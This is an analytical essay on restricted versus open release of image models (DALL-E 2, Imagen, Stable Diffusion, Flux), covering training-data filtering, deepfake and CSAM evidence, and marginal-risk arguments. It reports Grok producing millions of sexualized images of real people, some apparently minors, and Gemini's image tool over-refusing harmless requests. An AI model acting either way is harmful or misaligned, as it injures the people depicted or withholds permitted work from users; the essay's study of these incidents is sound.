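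DreamBooth tested its fine-tuning method on 30 subjects, 21 objects and nine live animals such as dogs and cats. A separate image-recognition model measured how closely the generated pictures resembled real photographs of the subject. Two real photographs of the same subject scored 0.774 on average, while pictures from the fine-tuned Imagen scored 0.696 and those from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion scored 0.668. The two models followed the rest of the prompt almost equally well, scoring 0.306 and 0.305. For this purpose, people outside Google lost rather little by using Stable Diffusion, which they could download.

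Ruiz and colleagues also tried to get the same result without fine-tuning. They gave DALL-E 2 a picture of a yellow alarm clock, and gave Imagen a long description that mentioned even the yellow number three on the right of its face. Both models drew clocks, but neither reproduced that clock well. A user of OpenAI's website in 2022 could upload a picture and ask for variations, but could not train the model on a new object.

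On 6 September 2022, 15 days after Stable Diffusion became available for public download, an outside programmer began sharing a version of DreamBooth that worked with it. In *Dreambooth-Stable-Diffusion*, XavierXiao (2022) reported using Stable Diffusion because Google had made neither Imagen nor its weights available. Training took about 15 minutes on two professional graphics cards. As an example, XavierXiao taught the model to depict a large trash container from three photographs, then generated images of it on a beach and on the moon. Requests for a red version of the container, or for a dog on top of it, worked less well.

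XavierXiao used a learning rate one tenth of the one Ruiz and colleagues had used for Imagen, because the higher rate made the model bad at following the rest of the prompt. Google's paper supplied the idea, and the public weights let other people work out how to apply it to a different model. XavierXiao's instructions also cover the words "man" and "woman", so the method could be used on photographs of real people, including people who had not agreed to it.

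### Weights that few people can run

A public download is of little use to someone whose computer can't run the model, but this was only a minor obstacle with the image models of 2022 and 2023. Karlo ran on one graphics processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. DeepFloyd listed 16 gigabytes for the first two stages of its model, 24 with Stable Diffusion's upscaler added, and 40 for all three of its own stages.

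Large language models are a different case, and Solaiman and colleagues based their 2025 argument on this difference. They distinguish availability, meaning whether the developer has shared a component, from access, meaning whether people have what they need to use it. They divide access into three parts: resources such as hardware and money, technical usability, and utility, which includes the languages and types of input a model can handle.

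They compared four leading language models from early 2025. Two had public weights, and the hardware costs for those were high:

| Model | Processors needed | Approximate price of the processors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), compressed to 8 bits per parameter | 8 Nvidia H100s | $200,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B at full 16-bit precision, with its longest inputs | 12 Nvidia H100s | $300,000 |
| DeepSeek v3 (DeepSeek) | 8 Nvidia H200s | $256,000 |

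The prices cover only running the model, and they leave out servers, electricity and maintenance. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3.25 terabytes of memory, which would require more than 40 H100s costing about $1 million. By contrast, fine-tuning with DreamBooth took five minutes on one processor.

The other two models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were closed, but anyone with a credit card could use them through an API. A million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word) cost $30 from GPT-4 and $15 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both accepted text and images, while Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek v3 accepted only text. An ordinary person in early 2025 could therefore do more with either closed model than with Llama's weights alone.

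The comparison slightly overstates the cost of using open weights, because few people have to buy the machines. Other companies host Llama, and Solaiman and colleagues list a price of $16 for a million tokens of output. At that rate, the $300,000 for processors would buy almost 19 billion tokens. Someone who uses Llama this way depends on a hosting company, much as a GPT-4 user depends on OpenAI, but can switch to another company that runs the same weights. Users of GPT-4 or DALL-E 2 have no other source for the model if its developer withdraws it.

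How useful public weights are to an outsider depends partly on the outsider's hardware. A university laboratory with a few graphics cards could study Stable Diffusion in detail in 2022. The same laboratory could download Llama 3.1 405B, but it would probably have to rent computers to use it.

### What rivals can learn through an API

Even when the weights are private, outsiders can use an API to learn some of what a developer hasn't disclosed about a model. Solaiman reports that outsiders used a testing program from EleutherAI, a research group, to work out the sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 models through the API. Solaiman and colleagues list the theft of information about a model as a risk of offering an API.

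A rival can also use the model's outputs to train another model to imitate it, which is a form of distillation. This would be simple with an image model, because each prompt and the resulting picture form a captioned training example. At 2 cents a picture, a million examples from DALL-E 2 would have cost $20,000. Matching the 115 million examples used to train Karlo would have cost $2.3 million, assuming OpenAI did not notice and close the account. Kakao Brain trained Karlo on existing collections of captioned pictures instead.

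In 2026 the United States and China had a dispute over the distillation of language models. American officials accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of training on the outputs of American models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

A rival that distills a model trains a new one to imitate the original's answers, and the imitation is often imperfect. The rival doesn't get the original weights and still has to pay for training. But if it publishes the new model's weights, people can keep using the imitation after the original company has closed their accounts or retired its own model.

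## Why did OpenAI and Google hold their models back?

OpenAI and Google both gave safety as their reason for restricting access. OpenAI was concerned about fakes, harassment, explicit pictures and bias, and it wanted to learn from a small group of users before admitting more. Google shared most of these concerns and also distrusted some of the data it had used to train Imagen. These are much better reasons for keeping weights private than for keeping researchers out, and both companies published their methods anyway.

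### OpenAI's reasons

In April 2022 OpenAI published a document on DALL-E 2's "Risks and Limitations", organized by type of problem: explicit content, bias, harassment, misinformation, economic effects, and copyright and trademarks. OpenAI warned that such models "could affect how people perceive the authenticity of content more generally", as quoted in the AI Incident Database. If fakes look real enough, people may stop trusting real photographs. OpenAI also admitted that DALL-E 2's pictures "sometimes reinforce societal stereotypes", as BigDATAwire (2022) reported.

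The idea to start with a small group came partly from outsiders. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), OpenAI invited 23 external researchers in February to look for flaws in the system, and one of their main suggestions was to let in only trusted users at first. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that a developer can't predict many of the problems and that it was "valuable to get in contact with reality".

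Analytics India Magazine's *Why is OpenAI slow in releasing its innovation to public* reports that OpenAI capped these users at 400, including 200 of its own employees, 165 "company friends" and ten creative professionals. That leaves room for at most 25 researchers. The "company friends" included board members, a few people from Microsoft, and friends and family of the staff. So most of the 200 outsiders whom OpenAI described as "artists, researchers and trusted users" had a personal or business connection to the company.

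The people OpenAI chose for the preview could point out biased pictures, but they were unlikely to try making fake nudes of a classmate, so the company could learn only a little from them about deliberate misuse. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not chosen the group inclusively and that the preview might benefit some people more than others. It still thought limited access was the right starting point overall.

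OpenAI said it capped access at 400 users to keep the number of pictures low enough for people to review. This is plausible for the first weeks. Users had made 3 million images by 18 May, or about 70,000 a day. At five seconds per image, a dozen full-time reviewers could have looked at every image. By late September users were making 2 million a day, which would have required almost 350 reviewers.

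Early users of the preview flagged biased pictures, and OpenAI used their reports to design and test the change it made in July to diversify pictures of people. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times as likely after the change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. In the post reporting this result, OpenAI also argued that expanding access was part of deploying AI responsibly, because the company would learn more about real-world use. In April, it had used the need to learn to justify a small preview. The two positions are consistent if safeguards improve as access expands, but the need to learn doesn't determine how fast a company should expand it.

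### Filtering the training data

OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from DALL-E 2's training data. To find them, it first trained classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories, on a few hundred examples of what it wanted to remove and what it wanted to keep. It then had people label more pictures of the kinds that the classifiers got wrong. The company set the classifiers to remove too much rather than too little, reasoning that a developer can always train a model on more data later but has great difficulty making it forget what it has learned.

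Filtering the training data made gender bias worse. OpenAI tested this on GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, by training one copy on the original data and another on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the original data drew more men than women, while the copy trained on the filtered data drew men almost exclusively. Filtering had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers used for filtering might also be biased.

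To correct this, OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more influence during training. It trained another classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the original dataset or the filtered one, and gave each picture the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier assigns an 80% chance that a picture came from the original dataset, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the picture counts as much as four copies. Pictures similar to the ones OpenAI removed get high weights, which makes up for the missing ones. With this correction, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values.

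### Google's reasons

Google had a similar problem with its data and kept the model closed because of it. Saharia and colleagues had filtered pornography and toxic language out of one part of Imagen's training data. But another part was LAION-400M, in which outside researchers had found pornographic images, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. The Imagen team concluded that their model was "not suitable for public use at this time". They added that T5-XXL, the language model Imagen uses to process captions, was also trained on uncurated web text.

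Google's researchers also gave the risk of harassment and misinformation as a reason for withholding Imagen's code and a public demo. They reported that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin, and that its pictures of people at work tended to match Western gender stereotypes. These findings came from small internal assessments, for which the paper gives no figures.

To measure realism, the team showed human raters a real photograph and an Imagen picture with the same caption, and asked which looked more real. If the raters couldn't tell the difference, they would choose Imagen 50% of the time. They chose it 39.5% of the time overall, and 43.9% of the time after the team took out pictures of people. Less realistic pictures of people are a rather weak reason to withhold a model, because the difference is small and unconvincing pictures are less useful for deceiving or harassing anyone.

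Saharia and colleagues wrote that in future work they would "explore a framework for responsible externalization", meaning a way to let outsiders audit the model without giving everyone unrestricted access. Google does not appear to have published one. The Google Research page on Imagen still describes the framework as future work and doesn't link to one. Google may have written one for internal use, and its later steps with Imagen were cautious. But it presented its demo app as a way to collect feedback and its cloud service as a product, and neither was a program for auditors.

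### Where these ideas came from

OpenAI had already held back a model in 2019, when it released GPT-2 in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

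During the nine months between releasing the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, OpenAI gave four research institutions early access, some under a legal agreement, and monitored online forums where people had organized disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found people there talking about misusing GPT-2, but found no evidence that they were doing it. They thought media attention to OpenAI's announcement had started these discussions, which had declined by mid-May.

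Students at two universities also replicated GPT-2 during those months. One decided not to publish the result, while another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. The 2019 report concluded that OpenAI could no longer rely on secrecy, because motivated people could reproduce the larger models even if the company never shared them.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing a larger version each time until anyone could download the full model. With DALL-E 2, it gave access to more users over time but kept the weights private. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), which OpenAI cited in its risk document, gave a rationale for the second approach. Shevlane, a researcher at Oxford, argued that a model's weights are both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer who shares only part of the information has no good place to stop,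 because users will know either too little to use the tool at all or enough to use it for anything.

One of Shevlane's examples is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried that it would give offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could either do nothing with it or find a substitute for that code online and do whatever they liked.

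Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them the information they would need to modify or reproduce it. The developer needs controls on use, such as filters and the ability to close accounts, and must stop people from avoiding those controls by modifying the model or building their own version. GPT-2 doesn't qualify, because anyone who had downloaded it could alter it. OpenAI's next language model, GPT-3, qualifies because customers could use it only through OpenAI's servers and the company prohibited uses such as spam.

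DALL-E 2 only partly met the standard. OpenAI controlled how people used the model and kept its weights and code private, but it published a paper that helped others build their own versions.

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, objected to each company making these decisions alone. They published their proposal on 17 May, six days before Google announced Imagen. They wanted a review board that included people from universities, civil society and the companies. A researcher would apply to study a particular model, explaining what access the project needed and how to manage the risks. The board would make a recommendation, and the developer would have the final say, but others could see when a developer had ignored the advice.

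Liang and colleagues also distinguished three groups: a developer's trusted colleagues, people approved after answering a public call, and the general public. They considered the second group particularly important. OpenAI's first users were mostly people it already trusted. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* had proposed a neutral board to choose early users, partly because testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. In 2023 Solaiman wrote that the field still had no standards body for these decisions.

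### What each reason counts against

A developer can publish a method, let selected researchers test the model, open a service or share the weights. A good reason against doing one of these can be a poor reason against another. Neither company broke its reasons down this way, so the entries in this table are judgments based on what each step lets people do:

| Reason | Publishing the method | Access for selected researchers | Opening a service | Sharing weights |
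|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fakes, harassment and explicit pictures | Somewhat, since others can build a similar model | Hardly | Yes, but filters and bans help | Strongly |
| Bias and stereotypes | No | No, researchers can help measure it | Yes | Yes, though outsiders could also study and correct it |
| Offensive training data | No | No, researchers can help find it | Yes | Yes |
| Poor pictures of people | No | No | Weakly | Weakly |
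| Need to learn from a few users first | No | No | Only against opening quickly | Yes, since nobody can recall weights |
| Spurring others to build similar models | Strongly | Weakly | Yes, since a service shows what is possible | Strongly |

Misuse is the clearest reason, because a company can block people on its own service but not people who have the weights. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports no evidence that people made intimate images of individuals at scale with DALL-E 2. A few dozen researchers whose requests the company can read pose much less risk than the public does.

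Google could have been even more careful and still allowed some outside testing. Liang and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the developer runs a test for an outside researcher and sends back the results, so the researcher never has direct access to the model. This takes up the developer's time and doesn't suit research that needs a lot of trial and error, but it would have been enough to count how many of the surgeons in Imagen's pictures were men. The risk of misuse therefore can't explain why Google put off all outside auditing.

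Concern about bias is a reason to give researchers access. Much of Google's evidence against opening Imagen came from outside researchers' work on LAION-400M, a part of the training data they could examine because it was public. Nobody outside Google could examine the 460 million captioned images from the company's internal datasets.

The companies' decision to publish their methods is harder to explain, given how worried they were about misuse. Liang and colleagues count a paper as a form of release, but note that in practice a paper alone is rarely enough to reproduce a model fully. A paper mostly helps organizations that can afford to train a model, which harassers generally can't. But one of those organizations may then share its model's weights with everybody.

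In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued that publishing the details of how to train a model cancels out every other limit on access. They also argued that merely showing something is possible makes it easier for others to raise money to copy it.

OpenAI had anticipated copycats. In its risk document, as quoted by Vox, it conceded that even a harmless preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies and tactics". Casper and colleagues overlooked this sentence when they complained that OpenAI had hardly discussed copycats, but they were right that it gave the problem little space. OpenAI went ahead with both the paper and the preview.

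Casper and colleagues write that Stability AI confirmed DALL-E 2 as a principal source of inspiration for Stable Diffusion, but the core method didn't come from OpenAI's paper. Robin Rombach and others had published that method, latent diffusion, in December 2021, and the Imagen team used a latent diffusion model as one of their comparisons. In Stable Diffusion's model card, the developers credit the Imagen paper with the idea of using a fixed, pretrained text encoder. Within three months of Google's announcement of Imagen, anyone could download a model that used this idea.

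### Money, reputation and copyright

Critics suspected other motives, especially commercial ones. Analytics India Magazine pointed to OpenAI's 2019 change from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company, Microsoft's $1 billion investment that year, and Microsoft's exclusive license to GPT-3.

OpenAI was fairly open about wanting to sell DALL-E 2. It called the model a research project in April, but *Move over, Photoshop* (Kahn, 2022) noted that the company's language research had often turned into products within about 18 months. Alex Nichol, one of the model's developers, suggested customers such as magazine designers and game companies. ETCentric's *DALL-E 2 by OpenAI Creates Images Based on Descriptions* reported that OpenAI hoped to offer the model to other companies' apps later. Shevlane wrote that OpenAI had earlier put GPT-3 behind an API partly for commercial reasons.

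Commercial advantage explains very well why the weights were kept private, because few people would pay 13 cents a request for a model they could run at home. It doesn't explain the slow preview, which was free and kept a million potential customers waiting. It also fits poorly with the papers, which included layer sizes and learning rates that a company would not have published if it mainly wanted to protect a trade secret.

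Competition probably made OpenAI less cautious. Brundage told Vox that some OpenAI researchers were excited to get DALL-E 2 out because they saw others catching up.

The cost of running DALL-E 2 explains some of the limits, such as the daily cap on images that NPR reported. A company with too few servers has to ration access whether or not the model is dangerous. Cost doesn't explain Google's decision well, because serving a few dozen researchers would have added little load for one of the world's largest computing companies.

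Concern for reputation is a plausible motive for both companies, but it is hard to prove. In May 2022 OpenAI reported that moderators had flagged less than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared, and had confirmed about 30% of those as violations. The Decoder calculated from this that 450 of 3 million images were violations, and warned that wider use could bring a flood of negative impressions. The true number was probably much lower, because OpenAI's percentage didn't cover images that users never downloaded or shared. But in September, when users were making 2 million images a day, the same proportion could have meant up to 300 violations daily. Google had an even better-known name to protect. But it also published a list of Imagen's biases, which a company concerned only with its reputation would have kept to itself.

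OpenAI cited copyright and privacy as reasons for removing near-duplicate images from its training data, which cut the dataset by almost a quarter. An earlier model had copied a few hundred training images when OpenAI tested it on 50,000 captions, and a model trained on the reduced dataset copied none. Fear of copyright lawsuits would give a company a reason to keep its data and weights private, since outsiders could search either for copied work. This is an inference, as neither company gave that reason.

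### Did Stable Diffusion hurry OpenAI?

OpenAI was already widening access to DALL-E 2 before Stability AI let everyone download Stable Diffusion. The Decoder reported in April that OpenAI planned an official launch for the summer, and the paid beta began a month before Stable Diffusion's public release. OpenAI ended its waitlist five weeks after that release, so competition may have prompted that step.

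Stable Diffusion probably still led OpenAI to drop the waitlist somewhat earlier, though this is a guess from the order of events, since OpenAI did not give it as a reason. GPT-3 customers had to wait for approval until November 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI introduced its API, while DALL-E 2 went from announcement to open sign-up in under six months. OpenAI had more experience by then, and with 1.5 million users already admitted, dropping the waitlist was a small step. But a waitlist also protects people less once anyone with a good graphics card can make similar pictures without a filter, and it gives customers a reason to go elsewhere.

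## Did holding back prevent harm?

OpenAI and Google kept the weights of DALL-E 2 and Imagen private, so nobody outside the companies could retrain those two models for abuse. This did not limit abuse in general for long, because Stable Diffusion's weights became public in August 2022 and people used those instead. Closed services have also caused serious harm, most clearly in January 2026, when xAI's chatbot Grok posted millions of sexualized images, many of them altered photographs of real people.

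The best figures on misuse of DALL-E 2 itself are the ones that OpenAI published in May 2022, during the research preview. The company had flagged less than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images, and confirmed about 30% of those as violations:

$$0.0005 \times 0.30 = 0.00015$$

That is fewer than 150 confirmed violations per million downloaded or shared images.

The rate is low, but OpenAI had chosen the first users, and many of them were friends or colleagues of its staff. Users with a confirmed violation lost their accounts, which other people were waiting to get. OpenAI had also asked users not to share realistic pictures with faces. It believed this had limited the harm but did not explain why. The count left out images that nobody downloaded or shared, so users who complied also kept some of the riskiest pictures out of it.

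The rate also depends on how many violations OpenAI noticed. If its system and reviewers caught only one in ten, the true figure could have been as high as 1,500 per million. OpenAI's update has no estimate of how many they missed. A rate from after September 2022, when anyone could sign up, would be more informative, but OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

### What people did with open weights

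Because nobody can count the pictures people make on their own computers, researchers have examined the training data behind Stable Diffusion, the abuse images that turn up online, and the altered models people share.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion captioned images. Stability AI and its partners had trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it. Thiel compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material, and used image-recognition programs to find further candidates. The researchers did not look at the abuse images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. They reported matches to an American child protection organization, and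 a Canadian one confirmed them where it could. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* reports that the search found 3,226 suspected items and that outside organizations confirmed 1,008 of them.

This finding gave some support to Google's caution. The Imagen team had distrusted LAION-400M, the smaller dataset that supplied part of their training images, and LAION took it offline along with LAION-5B in December 2023. LAION republished LAION-5B the following year after removing thousands of links, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being 'Cleaned' of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024). The cleanup did not change models already trained on the old version.

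The suspected items made up less than one in a million of the images in LAION-5B, so it is hard to tell how much they affected Stable Diffusion. In a 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, the child safety nonprofit Thorn considered version 1.5 of the model a uniquely high risk, partly because of these images and partly because the developers had trained it on both explicit pictures of adults and ordinary pictures of children. Thorn added that models built on version 1.5 were still the most popular means of making AI-generated abuse images in dark-web groups. *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, had already linked progress in open-source image models to the production of abuse material. OpenAI had filtered sexual pictures out of DALL-E 2's training data, so the model's weights would have been less suited to this purpose if they had leaked,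 though probably not useless.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds child sexual abuse material and works to have it removed, has monitored AI-generated images since early 2023. It counted 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025 (IWF, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026), 14% more than in 2024 (IWF, *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Videos account for the whole increase, rising from 13 to 3,443, so still images must have fallen, from roughly 7,000 to about 4,500. Still images then rose steeply, to 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

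The count fell by a third and then almost tripled in yearly terms, so it probably depends partly on where the analysts looked and what people reported to them. The IWF counts the images it finds and assesses, which may be a small share of those that exist. The published totals also don't separate images made with open-weight models from those made with closed services, so they don't show how much of the increase is due to public weights. The IWF notes that AI images are still a comparatively small part of the abuse material it deals with. It wants laws requiring companies to build tools that cannot produce such images, as bdnews24.com's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reported.

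Much firmer evidence connects open weights to deepfakes of adults, meaning realistic fake pictures of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) studied variants, which are versions of a model that someone has fine-tuned and put online. On Civitai, a website for sharing image models, uploaders can tag a variant "Celebrity" if it draws a particular person. The study found 34,439 variants with this tag, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Of the 100 most popular variants, 97 depicted women. Some of the targets weren't celebrities in the usual sense, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

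They then looked more closely at variants of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, an open-weight model that the company Black Forest Labs published in August 2024. They searched Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models, left out variants that hardly anyone used, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand:

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
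| Made to depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
| Share of these depicting women | 95% | 97% |
| Downloads of these on Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they judged each variant by its name, tags and description. They can't tell how many sexual images people made, because one download might lead to thousands of pictures or to none. About 15% of the "Celebrity" variants also had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had the tag "nude", but Civitai prohibits suggestive depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to avoid such words. The study also left out variants that people shared privately.

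The websites that host these variants can still limit them. Hawkins and colleagues found 799 Stable Diffusion variants of real people on Civitai, 11% of those they examined there, but only 11 on Hugging Face, or 0.3%. Hugging Face prohibits publishing content about people without their consent, while Civitai's rules did not clearly prohibit the models themselves. The sites also attract different users, which may explain part of the difference. A small number of people uploaded a large share of the variants on Civitai, and one account uploaded 975. Civitai also bans realistic depictions of children, and the study found no variants there made to produce them.

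### Harm from closed services

Grok's users could alter pictures without model weights or a powerful computer. They posted a request on the social network X, often under someone else's photograph, and Grok publicly posted the altered picture. Interest surged on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days, Grok posted over 4.4 million images, about 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the nine days before.

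The New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimated how many of Grok's images were sexual. It also reported a separate estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online abuse. AI Forensics published a third analysis in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

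| | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, sorted by two AI models, with a selection checked by hand | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000 | About 65% were sexualized images of men, women or children, or 3 million in 11 days |
| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

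The CCDH used a broad definition that included swimwear and underwear, so some of its 3 million images may have been jokes people made about themselves, as Musk did. It also estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 sexualized images of children. This estimate is based on 101 images in a sample of 20,000, or about 0.5%, applied to the total of 4.6 million images given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Chance alone could put the true number about a fifth higher or lower. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material. The CCDH's category is wider than the legal definition the IWF uses, so the number isn't comparable with the IWF's yearly totals.

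The CCDH's figure for children alone still comes to about 5,000 per million Grok images, more than 30 times OpenAI's upper limit for confirmed violations of every kind during its preview. OpenAI would have had to miss about 97% of violations for its true rate to be that high. Some of the difference is due to who used each system, since OpenAI picked its users and Grok was open to the public on X.

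On 8 January X restricted image requests to Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later X announced that the account would no longer make pictures of real people in revealing clothes. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The changes did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still generate sexual content in private.

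Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had begun investigations by then, and AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported that several countries had banned Grok. Regulators have been much slower than X. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. It opened the inquiry after widespread reports of sexual deepfakes of adults and children, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In September, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A separate EU ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nudes from photographs of clothed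 people, took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

Google had a different kind of problem in February 2024 with Gemini, the chatbot it had just renamed from Bard. It had recently added an image generator built on Imagen 2. Users who asked for historical scenes got, among other things, pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google paused the generation of all pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't accounted for prompts where a range made no sense. It also admitted that the model had become too cautious and refused harmless requests. About six months later, Google brought back pictures of people with a newer model, at first only for paying subscribers.

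These pictures were offensive and misleading, but nobody was undressed in them, and no estimate of their harm is comparable to those for Grok. Google's mistake came from a measure to reduce bias, much like the one OpenAI had introduced for DALL-E 2 in July 2022. Because Google ran the model on its own computers, it could stop the model from making these pictures for everyone within days. Stability AI could not do that with the copies of Stable Diffusion that people had downloaded.

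### What does one more release add?

An image model can be used for abuse, but so can Photoshop. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the extra risk of misuse that it creates compared with closed models or technology that already exists. They proposed six steps for estimating it:

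1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open-weight models.
3. Establish what defenses already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, after allowing for those defenses.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to fake intimate images. People had altered photographs with Photoshop for years, and a bot on the messaging app Telegram had produced over 100,000 sexualized images of women with older AI methods. Open-weight models still added to the risk, because people could fine-tune them to depict a chosen person and then share the fine-tuned model with others who had no technical skill. Developers of closed models could enforce limits that did not hold for open ones. Kapoor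 and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was considerable and that good defenses would be hard to find. They thought it was too late to stop the models from spreading, since the models ran on ordinary laptops and even phones. They considered it more realistic to act against variants made for abuse and against the distribution of the images.

Kapoor and colleagues judged that the open-weight models available in early 2024 added little marginal risk in automated searches for software flaws. They had seen no evidence that attackers were using such models successfully, and defenders could use the same models. Their method allows different conclusions about two kinds of misuse of equally open models, which a general argument about openness does not. They acknowledge that it doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, so it isn't enough to decide whether a developer should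 publish weights.

An obvious objection is that small additions accumulate. Suppose each new model increases the amount of abuse by 10% over the level just before its release. Every developer could honestly call this a modest marginal risk, but after ten releases the level would be

$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$$

times what it was at the start. The tenth developer compares its model with a world that already contains the other nine. Comparing each release with a fixed date as well, such as the month before Stable Diffusion, would make the total visible, though it would not show which developer was responsible for how much.

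Flux may be an example. Hawkins and colleagues found a substantial jump in new "Celebrity" variants on Civitai in August 2024. By then, anyone who wanted to make deepfakes had been able to use Stable Diffusion for two years, so a developer could have argued that another open-weight model would add little. In the sample the researchers labelled by hand, the Flux variants of real people had almost as many downloads as the Stable Diffusion ones, despite being available for much less time. The timing does not prove that Flux caused the jump. Fine-tuning was also getting cheaper, and some people who used Flux would otherwise have used Stable Diffusion.

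A developer's measurement of marginal risk can also be correct at release but out of date a year later. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that, for language models, a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because other people's fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections. It recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a new evaluation.

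Closed services need the same scrutiny. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that a closed release is safer without checking its safeguards. By January 2026 people had been making sexual deepfakes with open weights for more than three years, but Grok still added greatly to the harm because it was easy to use and posted its pictures where the victims and their acquaintances would see them. One of the largest deepfake forums hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues, while Grok posted about 200,000 sexualized images of women a day. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2025 that simple interfaces make it easier for people without technical skills to create harmful material.

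### Private weights, safeguards and delay

Keeping the weights private stopped people from fine-tuning DALL-E 2 and Imagen, so none of the variants on Civitai came from either model. But most people who wanted to make such a variant probably turned to Stable Diffusion, and later to Flux. Özcan and colleagues describe the general problem that one company may judge a model too dangerous to publish while another is free to publish a similar one after very little testing. OpenAI and Google could therefore reduce the total harm only until someone else offered a good substitute.

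Safeguards probably did more than private weights to limit misuse of DALL-E 2 itself. DALL-E 2 and Grok were both hosted services, but they treated pictures of real people very differently. By July 2022 OpenAI was rejecting uploads that contained realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. Grok accepted other people's photographs and undressed the people in them. Grok's pictures were also more realistic, they were posted automatically on a social network, and the chief executive of the company behind it had started a craze for bikini pictures. But when X changed its rules for Grok's account, the pictures changed within days, which suggests that the rules mattered a lot.

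A developer can enforce such rules only on people who depend on its service, so keeping the weights private helped by making the safeguards hard to avoid. Choosing who could use the model probably also helped at first. But without a violation rate for the 1.5 million people who were using DALL-E 2 by September, nobody outside OpenAI can separate the effect of choosing users from that of the filters.

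If OpenAI or Google had published its model's weights on the day it announced the model, people would have had a capable open-weight image model only a few months sooner. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion for download about four and a half months after OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, and three months after Google announced Imagen. Abusers might have gained little from the extra months, because both systems were larger than Stable Diffusion and harder to run at home.

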